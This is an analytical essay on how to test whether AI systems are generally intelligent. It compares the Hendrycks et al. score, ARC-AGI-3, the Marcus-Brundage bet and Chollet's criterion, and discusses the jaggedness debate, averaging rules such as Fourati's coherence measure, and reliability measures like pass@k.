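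Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The 110 private ones are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, because the foundation believes developers' models had learned the style of its earlier benchmarks. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

Marcus, a sceptic, and Brundage, an optimist, negotiated their list of tasks, starting from two lists that Marcus had already published. This is less systematic than deriving tasks from a theory of intelligence, but because both agreed to the tasks before knowing the result, neither can easily complain afterwards that the tasks were the wrong ones.

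### Comparing the system with people

Hendrycks and colleagues take their human standard from existing exams and benchmarks. For example, a system must get the top mark on two Advanced Placement exams to earn a point for physics. American students take these exams at the end of university-level courses in secondary school, and the top mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better. For writing, the system needs at least four out of six on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

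A full score is far above what most graduates could manage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. But they don't give a score for an ordinary graduate, which makes any score below 100 hard to interpret. A system with 57 would be far behind a typical graduate who scored 95, but fairly close to one who scored 70. Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people. They propose testing a representative sample of adults, which would fix this once the tasks exist.

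The ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Participants had no instructions or training, and most attempts lasted less than ten minutes.

The foundation's headline claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that, for each game, some ordinary people can solve it. This is much weaker than saying that an ordinary person can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible if at least two of them completed every level. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a game could still be included if eight of the ten failed to complete it. The standard for efficiency is slightly better than average. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who finished it by how few moves they needed and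 takes the upper-median player, who would be third out of five.

Marcus and Brundage mostly define their human standards by reputation, such as that of a Pulitzer Prize or the *New York Times* obituary page. People roughly understand these standards, but two judges could easily disagree about whether a screenplay deserved an Oscar. The standards can also drift. The obituary task is apparently one of four that Marcus and Brundage would expect of ordinary adults, but a later clarification requires the quality of a newspaper that employs professional obituary writers.

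### Turning answers into a score

Each of Hendrycks's ten domains is worth ten points, divided among the narrower abilities within it. The rules often give no partial credit. A system earns the two points for commonsense only if it scores above 85 percent on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning and above 80 percent on one of everyday moral judgement. Science is also worth two points, and a system gets both if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could get full marks for science without knowing any biology.

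Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
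| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Adding up domain scores is controversial. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting every domain equally, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average.

The totals are also out of date. In August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model using the public instructions, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. If an outsider gave a 2026 model a score of 80, that might reflect more generous grading as well as a better model.

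In November 2025, ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI will arrive in 2028") reported that Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, put the chance of a model scoring at least 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. The researchers thought that long-term memory storage was the only domain that needed a breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering would close the other gaps.

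For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, without combining the percentages into a total. If a system beat 99 percent of people at reasoning and 20 percent at learning, an average of about 60 would hide the difference. They also want to state how uncertain each figure is, since a task may be badly worded or measure something other than the intended faculty, and a model may answer differently the next time.

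ARC-AGI-3 is scored with a formula. If the human standard for a level is *h* moves and the system takes *a* moves, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with *h* / *a* limited to 1.15, so that one brilliant shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. A system that takes 10 moves where the human standard is 10 gets 100 percent. With 20 moves it gets 25 percent, and with 100 moves only 1 percent. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks that half marks would be too generous for a system that needs twice as many moves as a person.

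Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished, and the final result is the average across all games.

Under these rules, a system that solves fewer levels can score higher. Suppose one system plays the first four levels of a five-level game as efficiently as a person but never solves the fifth. It scores 10/15, or 67 percent. A second system solves all five but takes twice as many moves as a person, and scores 25 percent. Its score is lower because the benchmark measures efficient learning. Someone who reads the score as the share of games a system can solve will badly underestimate a capable but inefficient system.

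However, the benchmark counts only moves, so it is strict about experimenting but lenient about thinking. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, internal computation is not counted, so a system can think for an hour before pressing a key. The human players had about 20 minutes for a whole game.

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will judge each task a success or a failure. The judges may consult anyone and take months. A task counts as a success if an AI could do it at modest cost (around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work), even if no company has built the product. The ten successes cannot come from ten entirely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed. Eight successes might therefore come from several specialised versions of a system, and the judges may comment on how general it is.

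### Setting the pass mark

| Test | Pass mark | What a pass would mean to its designers |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent | The system is AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | None | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Human efficiency on first sight, averaged over the private games | The system has closed one gap with people |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight tasks out of ten | Strong evidence that the system is general |

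A requirement of 100 percent is hard to defend if the test is meant to detect general intelligence wherever it occurs. A deaf professor could never pass, because they would miss the points awarded for recognising speech and musical rhythm. Khoja's forecast concerns a score of 95, which suggests that the last few points may not matter much in practice.

Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark, but they write that a system that lags behind humans in even one of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. This standard is demanding if "behind humans" means below the median. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. The real share must be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but most people would probably still fall below the median in at least one.

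Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's view that saturating ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove a system is AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

Marcus and Brundage's pass mark is well beyond ordinary human ability. They describe four of the tasks as what might be expected of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. Even a system that completed all six easier tasks would need two from the hardest group, such as a Nobel-calibre discovery and an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so hardly anyone in history could have passed. Success would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but failure would be weak evidence against it, because a system could be as generally intelligent as most people and still complete only four tasks.

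Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered an earlier version of the bet with a lower bar, three successes out of five, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. The current bet runs until the end of 2027, and no ruling on any of the ten tasks appears to be public. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning, but that forecast is now more than a year and a half old.

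### Why use fixed tasks at all?

Fixed tests leave much room for argument over tasks and pass marks, but other people can repeat them. That is the best reason not to rely only on experts' opinions of a system. If a laboratory reports that its model solved a puzzle, a rival can give the same puzzle to the same model. Nobody can repeat two months of conversation between a system and several hundred experts, because the experts would ask different questions the second time and would already know some of the answers.

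Fixed tasks also allow comparisons over time. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 on Hendrycks's test, and the table breaks down the gain by ability. Reasoning contributed seven points, mathematics and hearing six each, and long-term memory none. An expert who used both models could say that the newer one was much better, but would struggle to say by how much or whether its memory had improved at all. The standard also stays the same, whereas Lex Fridman feared that a panel of experts would raise theirs as they got used to the machine.

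The most useful property of fixed tasks may be that people can argue about a single one. The proof task in Marcus and Brundage's bet originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the task. Marcus and Brundage then made the task easier and left the other nine unchanged. The proof task now covers proofs that build on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries, or close to it, and the AI must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

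ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of argument easier by recording every move a system makes, along with its reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the two models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They could then see why a model had failed.

Such records help when people disagree about what a test measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a low score might mean only that a model has trouble reading a grid of numbers. The foundation disagrees, and cites an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and a harness from Duke University. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent, so the model could evidently read the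 grid well enough. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. Perception may still matter in other games, and the two sides can test that by showing the same model the same game in a different format.

Outsiders can scrutinize GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the benchmark in the same way, because they know how the two harnesses differed. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, even the standard harness let the model keep notes of its choosing. People still disagree about which score to use.

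The four designs have these strengths to different degrees. Scores on Hendrycks's test depend on the grader, and the outcome of the bet depends on a panel with broad discretion. ARC-AGI-3 has the most exact scoring rule, but outsiders can inspect only the 25 public games, which are easier than the unpublished games used for scoring. Publishing the rest would let critics check them but also let developers train on them.

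A repeatable result can still be wrong. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites work by Jung and colleagues on tests that gave moderately stable results when the items and prompts changed, but ranked the systems incorrectly. Repeating a test guards against luck and false reporting, but it can't show that the test measures general intelligence.

### Chollet's criterion

A fixed test also becomes less useful as AI systems get better at it. ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, consists of grid puzzles that take a person about 30 seconds each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 percent until 2024. Then models that reason at length before answering made rapid progress, and the foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, followed a year later. Each new version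 addresses limits that progress on the previous one had exposed, and all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

Chollet says AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this has happened, because a perfect score shows only that one set of tasks is no longer hard. The designers then have to look for another set, and by Chollet's criterion they should stop only when they can't find one. The foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, which it calls a moving target by definition.

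This makes the series similar to Demis Hassabis's expert test. In both, skilled people look for something the machine can't do, and their failure to find it is the evidence for AGI. Unlike Hassabis's experts, the series' designers turn each flaw they find into a written task, which anyone with access can give to the next system. They also have a workable standard for what makes a flaw obvious, which Hassabis leaves undefined. In ARC-AGI-3, a failure matters if at least two out of ten untrained people can do what the machine can't.

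The criterion also affects how to interpret a low score. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5 percent, even though similar models were already writing commercial software. The designers had looked for a weakness and found a large one, but the score doesn't measure the model's overall intelligence relative to a person's.

One objection is that the criterion is too strict, because a machine could surpass people at nearly everything and still have some harmless quirk that a puzzle designer could exploit. People have such quirks too. Two lines of equal length can look unequal to almost everyone, while a simple program that measures them gets the answer right, yet nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence. A defender could reply that the gap on ARC-AGI-3 was in learning an unfamiliar game without instructions, which is close to what most people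 mean by general intelligence. That is a good reply for this benchmark, but future designers would have to make the case again for each new weakness they found.

Chollet's criterion also does not say how many designers have to fail to find a weakness, or for how long, before the search can stop. The foundation needed a studio, hundreds of paid players and 414 candidate games to produce the current benchmark. If a similar effort found no such weaknesses in a future system, the system might have none left, or the designers might have looked in the wrong places.

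## Must a general intelligence be even across domains?

When an expert or a puzzle designer finds something a capable system can't do, people have to decide whether that failure rules it out as an AGI. A system that outperforms specialists in law and physics but can't remember yesterday's conversation could be seen as an AGI with a handicap or as not an AGI at all. People can agree on every test result and still disagree about this, because only some of them think a general intelligence must be roughly even across domains.

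### Olympiad gold and school mathematics

Demis Hassabis argues for evenness on the grounds that models with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make elementary mistakes. The contest sets six exceptionally hard problems for some of the world's best school-age mathematicians, and only about 8 percent of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

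At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis argued that human experts don't typically fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field. "A truly general intelligent system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness," he said, as Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*.

Someone who can solve an olympiad geometry problem can almost certainly find the area of a triangle, because the harder skill builds on the easier one. If a machine can do the first but not the second, it is probably solving the hard problem in some other way. It may have learned methods that suit olympiad questions without the understanding that a human contestant needs. Its olympiad results would then be weak evidence of how it will handle a new kind of problem, which is what people want to know when they ask whether a system is general.

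This is a good argument, but it only concerns unevenness *within* a field. It doesn't count against a system that is brilliant at mathematics but can't follow a novel. For evenness *across* fields, Hassabis relies on his definition of AGI, whose standard is the best that human brains have done. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a January 2026 Davos transcript in which Hassabis stresses that he means "all" human cognitive capabilities and adds physical intelligence, citing elite athletes. A system that trails the best humans in any field is not an AGI by this definition, however good it is at the rest. Someone could accept his point about school mathematics and still reject such a demanding definition.

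Gary Marcus, who says he shares the definition, has also argued for a related view with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in reply to an essay in *Nature* which claimed that AGI had arrived. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply, they argue that the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on selected tasks don't establish such competence.

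They support this with a lesson from psychology that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. A human who sorted the photographs could also have described them, counted the people or guessed what they were doing. These abilities come together in humans but not in pigeons, so a tester who assumed otherwise would badly overestimate what the pigeons could do.

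Much of the reply concerns robustness rather than evenness, and some of its evidence is weak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from it. But companies can be slow to use a capable system for reasons such as cost, law and habit, so small economic gains don't show that a system lacks intelligence.

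### Nobody is good at everything

In the February 2026 *Nature* essay, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their fields range from philosophy to computer science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests described earlier.)

They argue that general intelligence can't require the ability to do every cognitive task, because humans are the clearest example of it and no human can do them all. It would therefore be unfair to require this of machines. In their view, general intelligence requires breadth, which means ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which means strong performance in those domains. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, quotes Chen as saying that people who demand more are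 confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

Chen and his co-authors grade the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They claim that the best language models have reached the first two and that very few people reach the third. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticise them for treating success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI. That describes the first tier fairly but leaves out the more demanding evidence in the second.

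A strong objection to Hassabis's definition is that no individual has ever had the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic gymnast combined. A defender might answer that AI should be compared with people collectively. University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is social and collective, not mainly individual. But the fair comparison would then be between a human society and a group of AI systems that cover for one another's weaknesses. Such a group might have very few gaps even if every member had many.

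The essay's argument is less effective against the point about school mathematics. It shows only that a general intelligence can have some gaps. Chen and his co-authors accept that there is a limit, since they say a pocket calculator is not generally intelligent despite its superhuman arithmetic. They also say that any exact threshold between the calculator and a human would be arbitrary. That seems right, but it means we can't use the comparison with humans to decide how many gaps are too many.

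Deciding which gaps to excuse is also difficult, as Daniel Story points out in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The essay starts from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that language models have no bodies, it calls requiring one an anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling because the definition is itself based on what humans can do. If human tasks set the standard, a system can't be excused from some of them on the grounds that they are human.

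The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the essay treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same. Someone could agree that language models have a kind of general intelligence, as a bright ten-year-old does, but reserve "AGI" for a system that matches skilled adults.

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had defended a similar position by comparing the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use by later standards, but historians recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many different kinds of calculation. The 2023 models might likewise be general already and only need improvement.

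The analogy works well for a model that is mediocre at everything, but less well for one that completely lacks a faculty. Making ENIAC faster would have made it a better computer, but making a model faster would not give it lasting memory. Computer scientists also define a universal machine precisely, as one that can do whatever any other computing machine can do, but there is no agreed equivalent for intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing, who invented the universal machine, would have applied the idea to intelligence.

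### Brockman's floor

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, takes a position between these two. In 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to thinking AGI had arrived. According to R&D World, he predicted that AGI would come within a couple of years and still be jagged, but that its "floor" would be high enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He admitted that the models of the time were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones.

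Brockman's proposal separates two kinds of unevenness that the word "jagged" covers. A system that matches a competent professional in nine domains is very uneven if it far exceeds any human in a tenth, and also if it is helpless there, but only the second kind of unevenness might disqualify it as AGI. A test for AGI could therefore ignore how well a system does in its strongest domains and check only that it meets a minimum in every domain.

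AI systems are very capable in some domains. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) claims that over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and several other major results. Even if all these claims are correct, they don't show whether the same systems can read a clock or remember a client.

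Hassabis and Brockman disagree less than their language suggests. Any reasonable minimum would include school mathematics, so a system that regularly failed at it wouldn't count as AGI for Brockman either. They differ over how high the minimum should be. Hassabis would set it at the level of the best humans in every field, including sport, which Brockman's phrase about using a computer leaves out.

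The word "almost" in Brockman's floor also leaves open which tasks an AGI could fail at. If an AGI can do 98 percent of the intellectual work that people do on computers, the other 2 percent might be obscure jobs that hardly anyone would miss, or it might include something many jobs depend on, such as noticing that an instruction has changed since last week. R&D World sets Brockman's remarks beside Marcus's criticism that the models do "stupid things all the time", such as drawing five hands when someone asks for three. His examples come from a talk in October 2025 and some may no longer hold, but a floor is supposed to rule out failures of this kind.

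### Do people have the same kind of gaps?

Chen and his co-authors point out that humans are prone to false memories and cognitive biases, and argue that such errors shouldn't disqualify machines if they don't disqualify us. Whether this is a good reply depends on whether human and machine gaps are alike. The gaps may differ only in which tasks they affect, or they may differ in kind, with machines failing in a way that generally intelligent people don't.

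Tasks that are easier for people aren't always easier for a machine. Hassabis's example, in which the machine fails what people would find an easier version of something it has mastered, is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in kind than it seems. Counting the letters in a word is trivial for someone who can see them, but a language model normally receives text in chunks that can be several letters long. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's trouble with spelling and proofreading to this. They gave GPT-4 no marks for recognising letters and GPT-5 full marks. GPT-4's failure therefore had more to do with how it received the words than with any general inability to reason about them.

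People who have mastered a task can also fail versions of it that are easy for a machine. Most adults know how to do long multiplication and can explain why it works. Nearly all of them would fail to multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads because they would run out of working memory. The problem requires no new ideas, and they could solve it with a pencil and paper. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point with chess, which humans can't learn to play as well as the best programs. But it still calls human intelligence far more general than that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which couldn't have gone out to buy milk.

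So an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses is not in itself a difference in kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that strange errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also warns that a high score on an IQ test is no reason to assume that a machine has broad abilities beyond the test, even though psychologists might reasonably assume this of a person.

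Psychologists can make that assumption because they know a lot about people. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that knowing an answer came from a human is relevant evidence about whether it shows intelligence, and that using this evidence isn't bias. He was discussing whether behaviour can establish intelligence at all, but his point also applies to evenness. An employer interviewing a lawyer doesn't check whether she can recognise a face or remember her own name, because people who can practise law nearly always can, but an employer buying a legal AI has to check. It is therefore fair to test a machine in more areas than a person, even if the standard in each is the same.

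People may also be better than language models at predicting where they will make mistakes. Another commenter at Daily Nous suggests that a philosophy professor could correctly predict roughly where her answers would be weak, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This was a guess, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that gives it some support. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even when the text said the evidence was uncertain. Someone who knows their weak points can ask for help before making a mistake, which makes uneven abilities much less dangerous.

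Finally, people can often correct their weaknesses. A mathematician who gets a restaurant bill wrong will see the mistake when someone points it out, and will probably be more careful next time. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that current models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world". If a model retains nothing a user says after the conversation ends, it will have the same weakness in the next one.

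Hassabis's claim would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could collect hard problems that both an AI system and a group of human experts had solved, write several simpler versions of each, and compare how often the system and the experts failed them. The experts would certainly make some mistakes. If the system made no more than they did, its mistakes in school mathematics would be the kind of slips people make. If it failed ten times as often, Hassabis would be right that there is a real difference, at least for that system. Reports of his talks give no failure rates for AI systems or for people.

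### Why the method of averaging matters

Anyone who combines a set of abilities into a single score has to take a side in this dispute, even if unintentionally. Suppose a system scores 100 percent in nine domains and 0 percent in the tenth. The *arithmetic mean*, or ordinary average, is 90 percent, which makes the system look nearly complete. The *geometric mean*, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. The *minimum*, or lowest score, is also 0.

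These rules differ in how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in mathematics fully compensate for ten fewer in memory. With the geometric mean, they compensate only in part, and nothing can compensate for a zero. With the minimum, only the lowest score counts, so strengths elsewhere can't compensate for it.

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues uses the arithmetic mean. The table applies all three rules to some invented scores and to GPT-5's ten domain scores, which include a zero for long-term memory storage.

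| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with vision raised from 40% to 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0% to 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| All ten domains at 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Under the arithmetic mean, a 30-percentage-point improvement in vision raises the overall score as much as the same improvement in memory storage. Under the geometric mean, the vision improvement leaves the score at 0, while the memory storage improvement raises it to 54. A developer seeking a higher score would therefore work on different abilities depending on which mean is used.

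In the last row, the stricter rules rank a system that can do almost nothing in any domain, which scores 1 percent, above a system that is perfect in nine domains and has no ability in the tenth. Hardly anyone would call the first system more intelligent. The arithmetic mean ranks these two systems correctly, but it would rate a system with perfect memory and no ability to reason as highly as one with perfect reasoning and no memory.

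A score that falls to zero whenever one domain scores zero also depends on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two domains, in which GPT-5 scored 0 and 40 percent. If they had combined the two, GPT-5 would have scored 20 percent for long-term memory, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would have been about 54 percent instead of zero, with no change to the model.

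Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90 percent overall with nothing for memory storage, which they say would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores beside the total. Their definition of AGI avoids the problem because it requires 100 percent overall, which a system can only reach by scoring 100 percent in every domain, whichever averaging rule the testers use. The averaging rule matters if the threshold is lower. At 95 percent, the threshold in co-author Adam Khoja's forecast, a system could pass on the arithmetic mean with 50 percent in one domain and full marks in the others.

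### A measure of coherence

Fares Fourati of KAUST in Saudi Arabia proposes a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that general intelligence needs "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain. No single kind of average captures this well, so he combines a family of them.

The family is called the *generalised mean*. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

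AGI(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When *p* is −1, it gives the *harmonic mean*, which is stricter still, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For a system with just two domains, at 100 and 25 percent, the arithmetic mean is 62.5, the geometric mean 50, the harmonic mean 40 and the minimum 25. If both domains were at 62.5 percent, all four would be 62.5.

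Fourati calculates AGI(*p*) for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is half the area under the curve. The curve is flat for a system that scores evenly across domains, so its final score equals its ordinary average. An uneven system's curve drops sharply as *p* falls, which puts its final score well below its ordinary average.

Fourati applied this measure to the two models Hendrycks and colleagues scored. GPT-4's score fell from 27 percent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Hendrycks and colleagues now publish a total of 57 for GPT-5.) GPT-5's curve falls from 58 at *p* = 1 to 50 at *p* = 0.5, 16 at *p* = 0 and zero at *p* = −0.5. He also tried the measure on four other models, using 17 ordinary benchmarks, and found that models with similar averages could have quite different coherence scores.

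The 16 percent at *p* = 0 is odd, because the geometric mean of a set of scores that contains a zero is zero. Fourati gets a positive number because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. The choice of constant has a large effect, even though none of the constants is a measurement of GPT-5's memory. With GPT-5's current scores, on a scale where full marks are 1, one millionth gives about 15 percent at *p* = 0, one thousandth gives about 31 percent and one billionth gives about 8 percent. The final score changes less, from about 23 percent with one millionth to about 28 percent with one thousandth, but it also depends on Fourati's decision to stop at *p* = −1, which he makes for practical reasons.

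In support of the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 measures the share of puzzles solved, not coherence, and with a harder or easier set of puzzles the two figures would not have been close. The measure is more useful for comparing systems than for judging how close any of them is to AGI. If developers publish the whole curve, readers can see how much of a model's score depends on ignoring its weaknesses.

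Fourati also appeals to research on people, which finds that those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that limits on working memory can hold back reasoning. The finding about working memory is relevant, though it comes from human minds. The correlation between abilities is less relevant because it describes how people differ from one another. The essay *general intelligence* compares this to studying flight. Someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air, and measuring which pigeons fly slightly better than others won't answer that. Similarly, the fact that good reasoners tend to have good memories doesn't show that a machine needs a good memory to reason.

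### Does a missing ability hold back the others?

The choice between these averages depends partly on an empirical question, which is how widely a missing ability affects performance. If it affects only the tasks that obviously require it, the arithmetic mean is roughly fair. A system that can't recognise a musical rhythm will fail at rhythm and probably at nothing else. If a missing ability limits performance everywhere, a measure closer to the minimum is better, because the scores for other abilities will overstate what the system can do in practice.

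Hendrycks and colleagues believe that long-term memory is an ability of the second sort. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, for example by pasting past conversations into its working memory. They say this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

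Their own results show that the limit is not universal. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage but got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. But an exam question takes minutes, so someone who will forget everything by tomorrow can still answer it. The effects of having no memory should appear in longer work, such as managing a building project, where a decision in week three depends on a conversation in week one.

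Researchers could test whether missing memory holds a system back by giving it and human professionals the same kinds of job at several lengths, such as an hour, a day, a week and a month. If it does, the system should do worse relative to the professionals as the jobs get longer. Researchers could then give the system a better way of keeping notes and see how much the gap shrinks.

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that software can sometimes make up for this kind of gap. But the games are short, and retaining a line of reasoning during a game is much easier than learning a job over several months.

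Notes also suit some kinds of learning better than others. An assistant with a good filing system can look up what a client prefers. It is harder to write down how to tell two similar accents apart, which people learn by listening to many speakers. A fair test would therefore include skills a system has to practise as well as facts it can record. If it could learn both with the help of tools, its missing memory would matter little, about as much as the fact that people need paper to multiply long numbers.

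David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares the failings of language models to neurological conditions, including one that severely damages memory, and says that he wouldn't deny general intelligence to people who have them. Most people would agree, but they might also say that someone with such severe memory damage can't do most jobs without help. Many definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, so a machine with the same condition could be generally intelligent in Duffy's sense and still fail a test based on work.

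With enough data, researchers could choose the rule for combining domain scores by testing how well each one predicts job performance. They would score many systems in each domain, measure how well the same systems do real jobs, and see which average of the domain scores best predicts performance at jobs not used to choose it. The systems would need to have different weaknesses. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so comparing them can't show how memory storage affects job performance.

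## How reliably must it succeed at tasks it can do?

A system's score in a domain doesn't measure how reliably it solves the problems it is able to solve. A system could score 60 percent in mathematics by solving the same 60 problems out of 100 every time, or by solving each of the 100 about 60 percent of the time.

### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers describe repeatability with two measures. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

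pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

If a system succeeds 60 percent of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent, and its chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5) is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The same system can therefore look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on the measure. The gap widens with more attempts, because the system becomes more likely both to succeed at least once and to fail at least once.

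For a whole benchmark, testers calculate each measure for every task and average the results. Systems A and B both averaged 80 on a test of 100 tasks, but they score differently on these measures. System A failed the same 20 tasks on all five runs, so it gets 80 percent on both. System B failed a different 20 each time. If those five sets of failures didn't overlap, B failed each task exactly once, so it gets 100 percent for at least one success and 0 percent for five out of five.

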